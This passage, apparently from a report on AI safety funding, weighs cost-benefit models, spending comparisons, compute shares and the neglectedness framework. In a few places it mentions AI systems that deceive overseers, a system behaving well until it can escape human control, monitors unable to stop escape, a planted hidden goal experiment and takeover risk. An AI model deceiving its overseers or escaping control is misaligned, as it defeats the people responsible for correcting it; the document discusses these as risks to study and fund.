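Lashkari's most damaging objection concerns the pace of AI. In the model, a person's income doesn't depend on what they spend on mitigation, so safety costs only the money spent on it. Lashkari observed that most of the mitigation proposals in a well-known 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and others would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented, went further in *i think we will be ok*. He wrote that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent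 AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that the economic value of AI is too high for anyone to do it.

If Gans is right, the main loss from safety is delayed growth and medicine, which no safety budget includes. Estimates of that loss vary enormously. Jones asked in an earlier paper how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. The answer was 33% under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, and 2% or less under more cautious ones. If AI also halved death rates from disease, even cautious people should accept about 25%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner put the limit at 0.28%, although they assumed that AI would raise growth to 30% a year.

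Gans's claim seems too strong. Better tests and safeguards could lower the risk at any given pace of development, and most AI safety researchers do this kind of work. But the guess about effectiveness used in the model covers every form of mitigation. A budget of several percent of GDP might be right for all of them combined even if research could use only a small part of it.

In *Existential AI risk*, another discussant, Chevalier (2025), compared the recommended sums with US spending on another danger of this kind, asteroid strikes. By her rough estimate, US programmes lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the country over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of $3 billion. With 340 million Americans, that implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. Using her figure in the corrected model would raise the risk at which spending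 becomes worthwhile from 2.4% to about 24%.

To explain this, Chevalier suggested that people may not regard extinction as the sum of everyone's separate deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 poll, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, so the low spending may reflect inattention more than what people actually want. Asteroid defence also protects every country, whoever pays for it, and most countries pay almost nothing. Jones's model can't capture this free-riding by governments because it has a single representative person.

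### Cost-benefit analysis of a list of programmes

A government can decide whether the next programme is worthwhile without knowing the ideal total spending. Shulman and Thornley take this approach and argue that it gives governments ample reason to act without any appeal to future generations. A policy that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelming would require extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies of survivors, and voters would reject it. Agencies already use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is based only on what people will pay for their own safety.

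Their example is a list of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. The calculation runs as follows:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
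2. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves an expected 181,500 of 330 million Americans.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the costs come now and all the benefits in ten years, a 7% yearly discount rate reduces that to $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even under these unfavorable assumptions, and Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefits. With the department's central value of life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

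Of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for biological threats, and AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. The total is therefore a poor guide to spending on AI, but the same method works for the AI item alone. At $646 billion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the chance of catastrophe, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers that chance by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley rely on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, or about 1% per decade, so the money would have to remove only 0.15% of the decade's risk.

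Their evidence that the reductions would meet this seemingly low bar is a judgement of plausibility. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the full list would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. If safety spending is as effective as Jones guessed, $10 billion would remove about 0.011% of the risk, about a thirteenth of the reduction needed. The two analyses use the same value for a life but different estimates of how much safety spending reduces risk.

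The same method shows how free-riding can leave a worthwhile measure unfunded. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States should not fund it alone, because Americans would gain only $646 billion, but if a group of countries shared the bill, each would gain more than it paid.

### Whether the field is a thousand times too small

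In October 2025, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times what the whole world spent on AI safety in 2024. The post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with their money or careers. The calculation divided $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, supposedly 1% to 8% of US GDP, by a little over $100 million.

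The upper figure is a mistake, since $1.5 trillion is about 5% of GDP and 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. The lower figure has more serious problems. Philanthropic funding has grown to about $1 billion, so $290 billion is now 290 times that amount, and including spending by companies and governments would narrow the gap further. Jones's $100 billion would be a hundredfold increase.

The unit error matters more than either. At a 1% risk, the corrected model gives no shortfall. At 5%, it gives a best budget of $1.1 trillion to $2.6 trillion a year, depending on whether one measures lives in years of GDP or of consumption. The thousandfold claim is therefore true if the risk is around 5% and safety spending is as ineffective as Jones guessed.

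*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even at the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who doubts the danger, a society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. Since actual spending is close to zero, they call the underinvestment colossal. But the amount a society should be willing to pay to eliminate a risk is only an upper limit on sensible spending. Spending that much would not make sense if it barely reduced the risk.

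One reader who commented on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk each dollar would remove, which the post hadn't mentioned. He also feared that spending $100 billion a year could do net harm, since many people in the field already accuse one another of making things worse. Another reader objected that charities can save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones used in his calculations. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but said the argument was aimed at policymakers, who use the higher figure for other decisions.

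The table uses the corrected model to show how much a government's decision can differ from a donor's. It keeps a 1% risk, half of it removable, and varies only the cost of eliminating half of the removable part. The middle column gives the best annual American budget over ten years. The last column gives a donor's cost per life, counting all 8 billion people.

| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best US spending per year | Cost per life saved by the first dollars |
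|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion (the baseline guess) | nothing | $1.1 million |
| $3.1 trillion | $630 billion | $110,000 |
| $310 billion | $170 billion | $11,000 |
| $31 billion | $27 billion | $1,100 |

In the second row, the ideal budget is about 630 times the field's present philanthropic funding, but a donor should still choose the malaria charity, which saves a life for $3,000. In the last row, the ideal budget is only 27 times present funding, but each of the first dollars does a hundred times as much good as in the second row, so the donor should choose AI safety. A 5% risk would cut the cost per life to a fifth in every row, which would bring the third row below $3,000 as well but leave the second far above it.

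## Comparisons with other causes, and work the counts leave out

Nobody knows what it would cost to halve the risk from AI, so many people judge the size of the AI safety field by comparing it with something else, usually work on climate change, a large conservation charity or AI development itself.

### Comparing one budget with another

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Donors are giving the whole AI safety field about $1 billion this year, so OpenAI's computing bill is about fifty times as large, up from about thirty times last year.

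Climate spending is harder to estimate. When Rockwell (2023) asked an online forum about AI safety ("AIS") in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, the replies differed roughly tenfold on what the world spends on comparable problems. Jackson Wagner wrote of governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a problem like climate change or military defence, while Linch guessed that the world spends tens of billions a year on reducing climate risk.

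Estimates like these depend on whether climate work includes work done for profit. Wagner included people who don't think of their jobs as altruistic but whose employers make, say, better solar panels. The usual AI safety figures leave out comparable workers, such as engineers who make a chatbot more reliable so that it will sell. Using the same rule for both fields would narrow the gap, though nobody has worked out by how much.

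The comparison with a single conservation charity was striking when the AI safety field had tens of millions of dollars a year, but it is much less so now that the field has $1 billion a year.

Even an accurate spending ratio shows that one effort is too small only if both need similar amounts of money. OpenAI's bill covers chips that answer customers' questions as well as chips that train new models. If its customers doubled, the ratio would get worse without any cut to safety work, and if chips halved in price, it would improve without making anyone safer. A seat belt costs a tiny fraction of what a car does, but that is no reason to spend more on seat belts. The comparison is stronger if each new generation of models brings new safety problems, because the safety work needed then grows with AI development.

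*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its 25% target on the nuclear industry, where safety takes at least 20 to 30% of the capital cost of many plants. The 205 is a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd arrives at it by comparing the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about $700 billion, with the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, which cost $3 billion to $6 billion. If the danger doubles with every five points, an assumption ptd calls heavily simplified, about seven doublings, or 35 points, separate the two, which leads to a score near 205.

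Nuclear engineers can estimate what safety costs because they know what to build, such as a containment shell and backup cooling. Nobody has a comparable design for keeping control of an AI system much more capable than people, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to AI.

### What a field that is no longer neglected would look like

Rockwell wanted a public standard because well-informed people had begun to suggest that AI safety was no longer neglected. Wagner proposed a field on the scale of climate work, with tens of thousands of people on strategy and law alone, many more on technical problems, and backup plans in case the main approach failed. He added that people who say "no longer neglected" often mean the much weaker claim that AI safety is no longer automatically the best thing to work on regardless of a person's talents.

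Carl Shulman, co-author of the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe programmes, wanted more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, and governments prioritising it even when it conflicted with goals such as winning an AI race. He warned that media attention would not be enough. Even after Covid-19, Congress turned down a good pandemic prevention bill. The AI safety field has since grown past a few hundred people, but it is much less clear that governments would put safety ahead of winning a race.

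Linch thought that roughly $1 billion a year went into preventing existential biological risks, and he used that figure to set funding thresholds for AI safety. If AI safety is ten times as important and tractable as that work, the two are equally neglected, relative to their merits, once AI safety receives $10 billion a year. At $1 billion, someone with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should already choose biosecurity. If AI safety is a hundred times as important and tractable, the thresholds rise to $100 billion and $10 billion.

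Philanthropic funding has now roughly reached the lowest of these figures. However, Linch adjusted his dollars for quality and assumed that biosecurity funding would stay the same, which he thought unlikely. His method is still more useful to a donor than a ratio to climate spending, because it compares what the money would do in each cause.

### A third of research budgets for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in Science in May 2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The Logic reported that Bengio and Hinton, two pioneers of AI, had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one. The paper cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

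Their paper lists research problems, including AI systems that deceive their overseers, testing for dangerous abilities and reducing bias, but doesn't estimate what solving any of them would cost. It also acknowledges that technical work might not solve them in time. The one-third figure therefore reflects how high a priority they think safety should be, rather than an estimate of what safety requires.

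The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the target, at a company with a reputation for unusual caution. But the target covers whole budgets, including salaries, and safety researchers may need less compute than their colleagues. The target also covers "ethical use", which Anthropic may not have counted.

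In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats this pledge as a forerunner of the current proposals. Because the pledge was for a share of a fixed stock, and OpenAI's computing bill has since tripled in a year, even full delivery would be a small part of what the company now uses.

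Gan, an economist, also built a model that gives a rough idea of what the one-third target might achieve. It describes a hypothetical company that uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Half of the company's safety knowledge requires no dedicated compute and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If the company kept serving its customers as before and gave safety a third of its research compute, safety's share of the total would rise from 5% to about 18%, and safety knowledge would accumulate about 46% faster. Gan assumed this curve rather than estimating it from data, but if returns do diminish steeply, any fixed share would achieve less than its size suggests.

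Newer proposals concentrate on limiting capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that the share used for capabilities research be capped. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Other research would then have more than a third of research compute, up from about 6%, even though its own compute would less than triple. Most of the remaining compute would go to customers.

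Larsen and Dean mainly want to buy time. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. A company could meet the one-third target in the same way, by shrinking capabilities research, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much safety work the company is doing.

Any such rule needs a line between safety and capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that this line is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and that companies have reason to relabel their work. They would therefore err on the side of classing harmless work as capabilities research.

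Counts of published work are less reliable than audited figures. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers replied that the search had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. They also said that companies seldom publish research that improves their best models. Safety's share of published work is therefore probably higher than its share of all the companies' research.

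### Academic research

The comparisons so far use the usual counts of AI safety work. In 2020 the researcher Gavin Leech argued that these counts leave out a contribution from universities about as large as the dedicated field's. Many academics work on making AI systems robust to unusual inputs, or on explaining how the systems reach their answers. These academics may never think about extinction, but some of what they learn could help control more capable systems.

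Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and used a simple formula for how much of their work was relevant:

*relevant share = (capabilities work × its overlap with present-day safety + present-day safety work) × carry-over to advanced AI*

Suppose 80% of the work is on capabilities and a tenth of that also makes present systems safer, while another 5% is directly on present-day safety. If a quarter of all this safety work carries over to advanced AI, the relevant share is 3.25%, or about 2,900 of 90,000 academics. Leech then discounted academic work by 80%, because people who aren't trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it. That leaves the equivalent of 585 dedicated researchers, close to McAleese's count of 600 technical staff. If only 2% carries over instead of a quarter, the result is 47.

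The inputs in this example are illustrative, and Leech did not much trust his own averages. One reader wouldn't have been surprised if working without existential risk in mind cut useful output by anywhere from 10% to 98%. Another thought the dedicated field did about 70% of all the valuable work, which would make everyone else's contribution a little under half the size of the field's.

These views differ less than they seem to. On one view, the field's effective size is about twice what the counts show, and on the other it is about 1.4 times. Neither adjustment comes close to closing a fiftyfold gap with a single company's computing bill, and Leech thought AI safety should probably keep its priority. A factor of two matters more to a donor who is close to the break-even point.

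Most causes also benefit from work outside their own field. For example, biologists with no interest in ageing discover things that help slow it. Outside help should therefore lower AI safety's ranking among causes only if AI safety gets more of it than other causes do.

### Companies, governments and China

Companies have their own reasons to make AI behave. Leech borrowed an example from Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, of a cleaning robot that simply minimises dust and so might throw away dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy it, so its makers would have to teach it what people want. A researcher who installs AI in hospital radiology departments described similar pressure. His team had to build extra models to catch unusual images and scans of the wrong body part. Some commercial work of this kind, such as training on people's ratings, began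 inside the AI safety field but is no longer included in counts of the field.

The headcount already includes government institutes, but the tally of donations leaves out their budgets. Adding those budgets would raise the funding total without necessarily adding many people.

Chinese research is easier to miss because counts that start from known organisations and their staff pages may leave out university groups. The research organisation Concordia AI found 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Two months of data are weak evidence of a trend, and paper counts don't measure how many people work on safety full time. Nick Corvino, who has written about the subject for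 the newsletter ChinaTalk, described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". China can therefore have substantial safety research even though hardly any of it would appear in a list of safety charities.

### Whether this work bears on the worst risks

The usual reply is that most of this effort addresses other problems. The responsible AI framework in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers fairness, privacy and factual accuracy as well as safety, so a count of all responsible AI work would include much that has no bearing on extinction. Even research that sounds relevant may not be. The radiology researcher who thought companies had plenty of reason to work on reliability also believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the systems work internally.

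Shulman made a similar point when a reader asked whether the rest of the world's contribution could be negligible. He replied that whole categories of work are attempted only by people focused on the problem. A company will fix a fault that annoys customers or gets it sued. It has much less reason to look for a system that behaves perfectly until it has the chance to escape human control, because customers would see nothing wrong until then.

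An outside assessment of nine AI companies is consistent with this reply. Existential safety was the weakest category, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The assessors credited companies with studying their models' inner workings and monitoring the models' written reasoning, but judged that these measures would not stop a sufficiently capable system from escaping. The institute behind the grades has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of its panellists share its concerns, so a sceptic could fairly want an assessment by other judges.

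One commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* claimed that no company does any safety work that could prevent extinction. If that is right, the standard headcounts are too high, because they include company safety teams. Anyone who excludes academics from the count for working on the wrong problems should apply the same test to people with "safety" in their job titles.

Researchers could gather better evidence than Leech's headcounts, which he wanted someone to replace with any measure of progress on the real problem. They could list the safeguards that companies rely on when they argue that a powerful model is safe to release, and trace where each came from. If many began as product engineering or ordinary academic research, the counts are too narrow. Researchers could also train a model to hide a harmful goal, then compare how often commercial reliability tests and the dedicated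 field's methods expose it. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, so a failure by the commercial tests would be more informative than a success.

How companies behave when safety is expensive would also be evidence of whether commercial incentives reach the worst risks. They clearly do if a company gives up profitable work over a danger its customers can't see. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, because it considers slowing pointless unless the whole industry takes part. He also found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business matter. The filing is written for investors, so its tone is weak evidence about Anthropic's research. The refusal to slow down on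 its own is stronger evidence, because slowing down would mean giving up revenue, which commercial incentives give Anthropic little reason to do.

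## How neglectedness enters a funder's calculation

Donors count the people and money in AI safety because they expect a dollar to do more good where others have spent less. One method for comparing causes quantifies this expectation by multiplying three factors, usually called importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created the method, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines its terms exactly.

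### How the three factors combine

The method splits the good done by the next dollar into three ratios that may be easier to guess than the whole:

*(good done / share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollars)*

The share solved appears in one denominator and one numerator, so it cancels, as does the proportional increase. This leaves the good done per extra dollar.

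Suppose the risk of extinction is 5%, the field spends $1 billion a year, and a second billion would remove 1% of that risk.

| Factor | Ratio | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Good done per share of the problem solved | 400 million expected lives for the whole problem |
| Tractability | Share solved per proportional increase in resources | 1% of the problem for a doubling |
| Neglectedness | Proportional increase per extra dollar | 0.1% for an extra $1 million |

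Multiplying the three values gives 4,000 lives for $1 million, or $250 each, as in the earlier comparison with a malaria charity.

The terms cancel only if tractability means the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation scored tractability qualitatively before adopting this definition, under which the figure might be 10% to 100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

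### Why past spending matters under logarithmic returns

Knowing how much a field already spends is most useful if tractability stays about the same as the field grows. Under logarithmic returns it does, because each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Going from $100 million to $200 million then achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, for a tenth of the money. Let *B* be the good done by solving the whole problem, *k* its tractability and *z* the total spent so far. Then:

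*value of the next dollar = k × B / z*

Cotton-Barratt (2014) arrived at almost the same formula unintentionally in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He started with research problems whose difficulty nobody knew how to estimate, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Suppose a problem yields nothing until people have spent a certain amount on it, and nobody knows whether that amount is $1 billion or $1 trillion. Someone this uncertain should consider a solution about as likely to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. Each doubling of total spending then has the same chance of success. As a rough test of whether this reasoning applies, he suggests that no tenfold range of costs should have more than a 30% chance of containing the true cost.

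His estimate of tractability needs two guesses. One is a larger total, *y*, that might be enough to solve the problem, and the other is the chance, *p*, of success by the time spending reaches it:

*k = p / ln(y / z)*

For fusion, he guessed that the world spends $5 billion a year and that success would be worth $1 trillion a year. He also guessed that there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have done 100 times as much work as they have so far. Using yearly spending in place of the total, he got $22 of benefit for every dollar spent. He offered this as a reason to do a more careful calculation with better numbers.

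Cotton-Barratt also considered fields that contain many separate problems. If the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones aren't generally worth more than the easy ones, people who solve the easiest first will get about the same benefit from each doubling of effort. He expected this not to hold near the beginning and end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than the rest.

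These are theoretical arguments, and data from real fields could contradict them. A commenter on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption to use before learning anything specific about a problem. The commenter gave the example of a Covid-19 vaccine. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to reach billions of people, while an increase from $100 billion to $200 billion would have helped a great deal.

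### When yearly spending rises from $200 million to $1 billion

Suppose yearly spending on a field rises from $200 million to $1 billion, which is about what donors now give to AI safety. If yearly spending is the right measure of resources, the next dollar does a fifth as much good as it would have at $200 million.

But the formula divides by everything spent so far, and research results can last. A field that had spent $200 million a year for five years would have spent $1 billion. After one year at the higher level of $1 billion, its total would be $2 billion, so the next dollar would do half as much good as before. The value of the next dollar would fall to a fifth only after four such years, when the total reached $5 billion.

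Whether total or yearly spending is the better measure depends on how long the work stays useful. A new training method may help for years, whereas researchers have to repeat a safety test for each new model. Cotton-Barratt points out that total and yearly spending rise at the same rate in a field that grows steadily, so the choice of measure doesn't affect how fast the value of extra funding falls. The choice makes a large difference after a sudden jump in funding.

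The fall to a fifth doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is or how hard alignment is. Both multiply the value of a dollar before and after the increase, so they cancel out of the comparison unless they change. A donor who learned during the same period that the risk was five times as high as she had thought would have no reason to give less. Alignment may also have become more tractable if researchers now have more capable models to experiment on.

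Leaving some spending out of the count also affects the result. If companies and governments spent an uncounted $500 million a year throughout the period, the true increase would be from $700 million to $1.5 billion, and the next dollar would be worth 47% as much as before.

The shape of the curve matters less in this case. In a spreadsheet model, Cotton-Barratt gave a field 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and had people work on all of them at once. Raising total effort fivefold, from 200 units to 1,000, cut the value of the next unit to about a quarter of what it had been, instead of a fifth. He suspected that even this small difference came from the model's fixed list of problems, since work in a real field usually raises new questions.

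Whether a fivefold fall should change a donor's mind depends on how close she already was to choosing something else. If the risk is 5% and saving a life costs $250 at today's funding, it cost $50 when funding was $200 million a year. Both figures are far below the malaria charity's $3,000, and the field could grow to $12 billion a year before its cost per life matched the charity's. For a donor who trusts the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, saving a life costs about $3,300 today but would have cost $660 at $200 million a year, so the field's growth is enough to make the malaria charity the better choice.

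80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, so users can add scores instead of multiplying. The neglectedness score falls from 5.4 to 4 as annual spending rises from $200 million to $1 billion. 80,000 Hours regards a total difference of three points or less between two causes, about a factor of 30, as a close call, so a drop of 1.4 points is well within the method's margin of error.

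Its scale also gives AI safety very different scores for people and for money. A staff of 1,400, roughly the lower estimate for late 2026, scores 5.7, so the field looks about seven times as neglected when measured by its staff as when measured by its $1 billion. The rule is to use whichever measure gives the lower score, on the grounds that it captures most of the resources. A donor who follows this rule would judge AI safety by its money, even if the field is short of experienced researchers rather than money.

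### Why other funders have stayed away

A field may be small because few people have noticed it, or because everyone who looked into it decided that money wouldn't help. If all other donors shared a funder's values and chose well, they would move money to whichever cause offered the most good per dollar until moving more wouldn't help. Under logarithmic returns, a cause ten times as important as another and equally tractable would end up with ten times the funding, say $1 billion against $100 million, and the next dollar would do the same good in both.

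A newcomer would gain nothing by choosing the $100 million cause because it was more neglected. She would do worse by choosing a cause with no funding, because donors in that world ignore a cause only when even its first dollar would be poorly spent.

Donors make mistakes and disagree about what matters, so neglectedness is some evidence that a cause is worth funding. But if two causes look equally important and tractable, and one receives ten times as much money, its funders may know something that a new funder doesn't.

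80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the outcome. Its rule of thumb is that a person who cares about something ten times as much as the average person can expect to do ten times as much good by working on it, judged by her own values. It applies this rule to future generations.

A donor who cares about future generations can learn something from how little the world spends on preventing extinction, because most governments and donors give those generations less weight than she does. She learns much less from one branch of AI safety receiving less than another, because Coefficient Giving and a few funders with similar aims decide much of that split and may already have considered and rejected the smaller branch's proposals.

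### Whether spending deserves a factor of its own

Anyone who can estimate all three ratios can already work out the good done per dollar, which raises the question of what the method adds. The fact that the middle terms cancel doesn't support the method, since any other pair would cancel too. The usual defence is that most people find it easier to guess what doubling AI safety research would achieve than what an extra $1,000 would.

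The method also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because the first dollar is an infinite proportional increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Another approach is to define tractability as the share of a problem that one more dollar would solve. Existing spending is then only one influence on tractability, along with political opposition, commercial incentives and the number of parties who must cooperate. On a graph of progress against money, existing spending determines where a field is on the curve, and the other factors determine the curve's shape. A funder would first rank causes by importance divided by spending, then check whether any other factor is strong enough to overturn the ranking.

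For example, a campaign for a treaty to slow AI development may have far less money than technical research, but it also faces opposition from companies and governments that a larger budget might not overcome. This approach shows how much a spending figure leaves undetermined, but it no longer gives a single score.

Diminishing returns are also less obvious if partial success is worth little. A method that keeps most AI systems under human control may not prevent a catastrophe if one sufficiently capable system escapes. Nearly all the value then depends on completing the final step, and it seems arbitrary to attribute more of that value to early spending than to late spending.

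Cotton-Barratt's model answers part of this objection because it assumes this kind of all-or-nothing problem. If nobody knows how much work the solution needs, the chance that the next dollar completes it falls as total spending rises. This answer is weaker if the solution is clearly far off, because an extra dollar today has almost no chance of completing the work and mainly makes the eventual solution arrive sooner.

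Cotton-Barratt estimates that, if other funders don't change their plans, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/*R* years, where *R* is the field's spending in the year it finds the solution. If the field is still spending $1 billion a year by then, an extra $1 million today saves about nine hours. If it has grown to $10 billion a year, the same donation saves less than one hour. The value of a donation now can therefore depend more on the field's future size than on its current size. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for future spending.

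### How much tractability differs between problems

These criticisms would matter less if causes differed enormously in funding and only a little in tractability. Kwa argues that they do. On the scales that 80,000 Hours uses, neglectedness varies by a factor of a million and tractability by a factor of 10,000. Kwa thinks the realistic range for tractability is closer to 100:

1. Take as a baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double.
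2. Under logarithmic returns, a problem one tenth as tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10% chance.
3. Most problems that have a solution at all are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, Kwa thinks, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony.
4. A problem ten times as tractable as the baseline would be almost certain to fall after one doubling, and important problems that easy seldom stay neglected.

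Cotton-Barratt's formula supports this, because tractability depends on the logarithm of how much more work a problem needs. Someone who expects a problem to take a million times the work done so far, instead of a hundred times, should lower their estimate of its tractability by only a factor of three. A low probability that a solution exists can reduce tractability much further, to nearly zero if the probability is itself close to zero.

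Kwa makes exceptions for problems that have no solution even in theory and for those that nobody has any idea how to approach, such as teleportation. AI safety may belong in the second group. A commenter noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, saw no promising way to approach the core problem. People who think current methods are making progress can use Kwa's range to argue for more alignment research, but people who agree with the institute can't, however little the world spends on that research.

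Very low funding can be a sign of low tractability. Another commenter looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and couldn't find any organisation to fund. A third suspected that progress on very different problems looks alike partly because of how people describe them. People tend to redefine a problem as whatever remains to be done. More than 90% of the world's people have enough to eat, for example, but nobody describes hunger as 90% solved.

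Even if Kwa is right, a hundredfold range is twenty times as large as the fivefold fall in value when AI safety funding grows from $200 million to $1 billion. A donor who is unsure whether safety research works would improve her decision more by finding out than by counting the field's money more accurately.

Much larger differences in funding are more informative. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health, some 300 times what donors give to AI safety, so AI safety would still score higher on these two factors if it were 100 times less tractable. But the comparison with global health as a whole leaves out the donor's option of giving to a malaria charity that does far more good per dollar than most health spending.

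### Choosing between fields and choosing between projects

80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can change a cause's score by redrawing its boundary. A well-chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, will usually look better than a broad one, such as global health. 80,000 Hours also says that importance and neglectedness must be measured for the same problem. Suppose $300 million of the $1 billion for AI safety goes to alignment research, which could at best remove half of the risk. Dividing the whole risk by $300 million would make alignment research look twice as valuable as it is.

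Some people would drop neglectedness altogether and ask only how much a particular project would achieve at current funding. A crowded field can still have an obvious gap, and three groups in a tiny field can be doing the same study. *Should you still use the ITN framework?* (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness) argues for estimating impact directly, even if roughly. It points out that GiveWell, the charity evaluator, also combines careful evidence with guesses, such as how much to trust a study.

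A funder who works this way still needs to know what other funders would do. If somebody else would have paid for the project anyway, her donation in effect pays for whatever that person funds instead, which may still be worthwhile. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a donor helps fund a malaria vaccine that others would have paid for, and might value the money this frees up for them at 80% of the same amount in her own hands. A field's total budget doesn't show whether a particular project has another willing funder, but she can often find out by calling the other grantmakers.

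80,000 Hours agrees that direct cost-effectiveness estimates are sensible where good data exist, as they do for many health programmes. It designed the three factors for work such as political advocacy and original research, where such data are rare, as they are for most AI safety work. A funder can compare two AI safety projects with each other more easily than with a malaria charity, because the size of the risk is the same for both and the funder can use ordinary evidence, such as whether AI companies use a team's earlier results.

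A neglectedness estimate is therefore most useful to someone choosing between fields whose funding differs a hundredfold or more, particularly if she can explain why others overlooked the smaller one. It is a poor guide to whether a field that has recently grown from $200 million to $1 billion a year should grow further. A better test is to compare the strongest proposals that funders now reject with the ones they accepted when the field was smaller. If the rejected proposals are nearly as good, the value of the next dollar has fallen by much less than the formula predicts.

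## How fast returns to research fall as a field grows

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption for someone who knows nothing specific about a field. Economists have measured how research output responds to more researchers in several older fields, and their estimates imply very different rates of diminishing returns.

### Why the next researcher might add less, or more

Researchers usually solve the easiest problems first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from web training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery again, so the next improvement takes more work.

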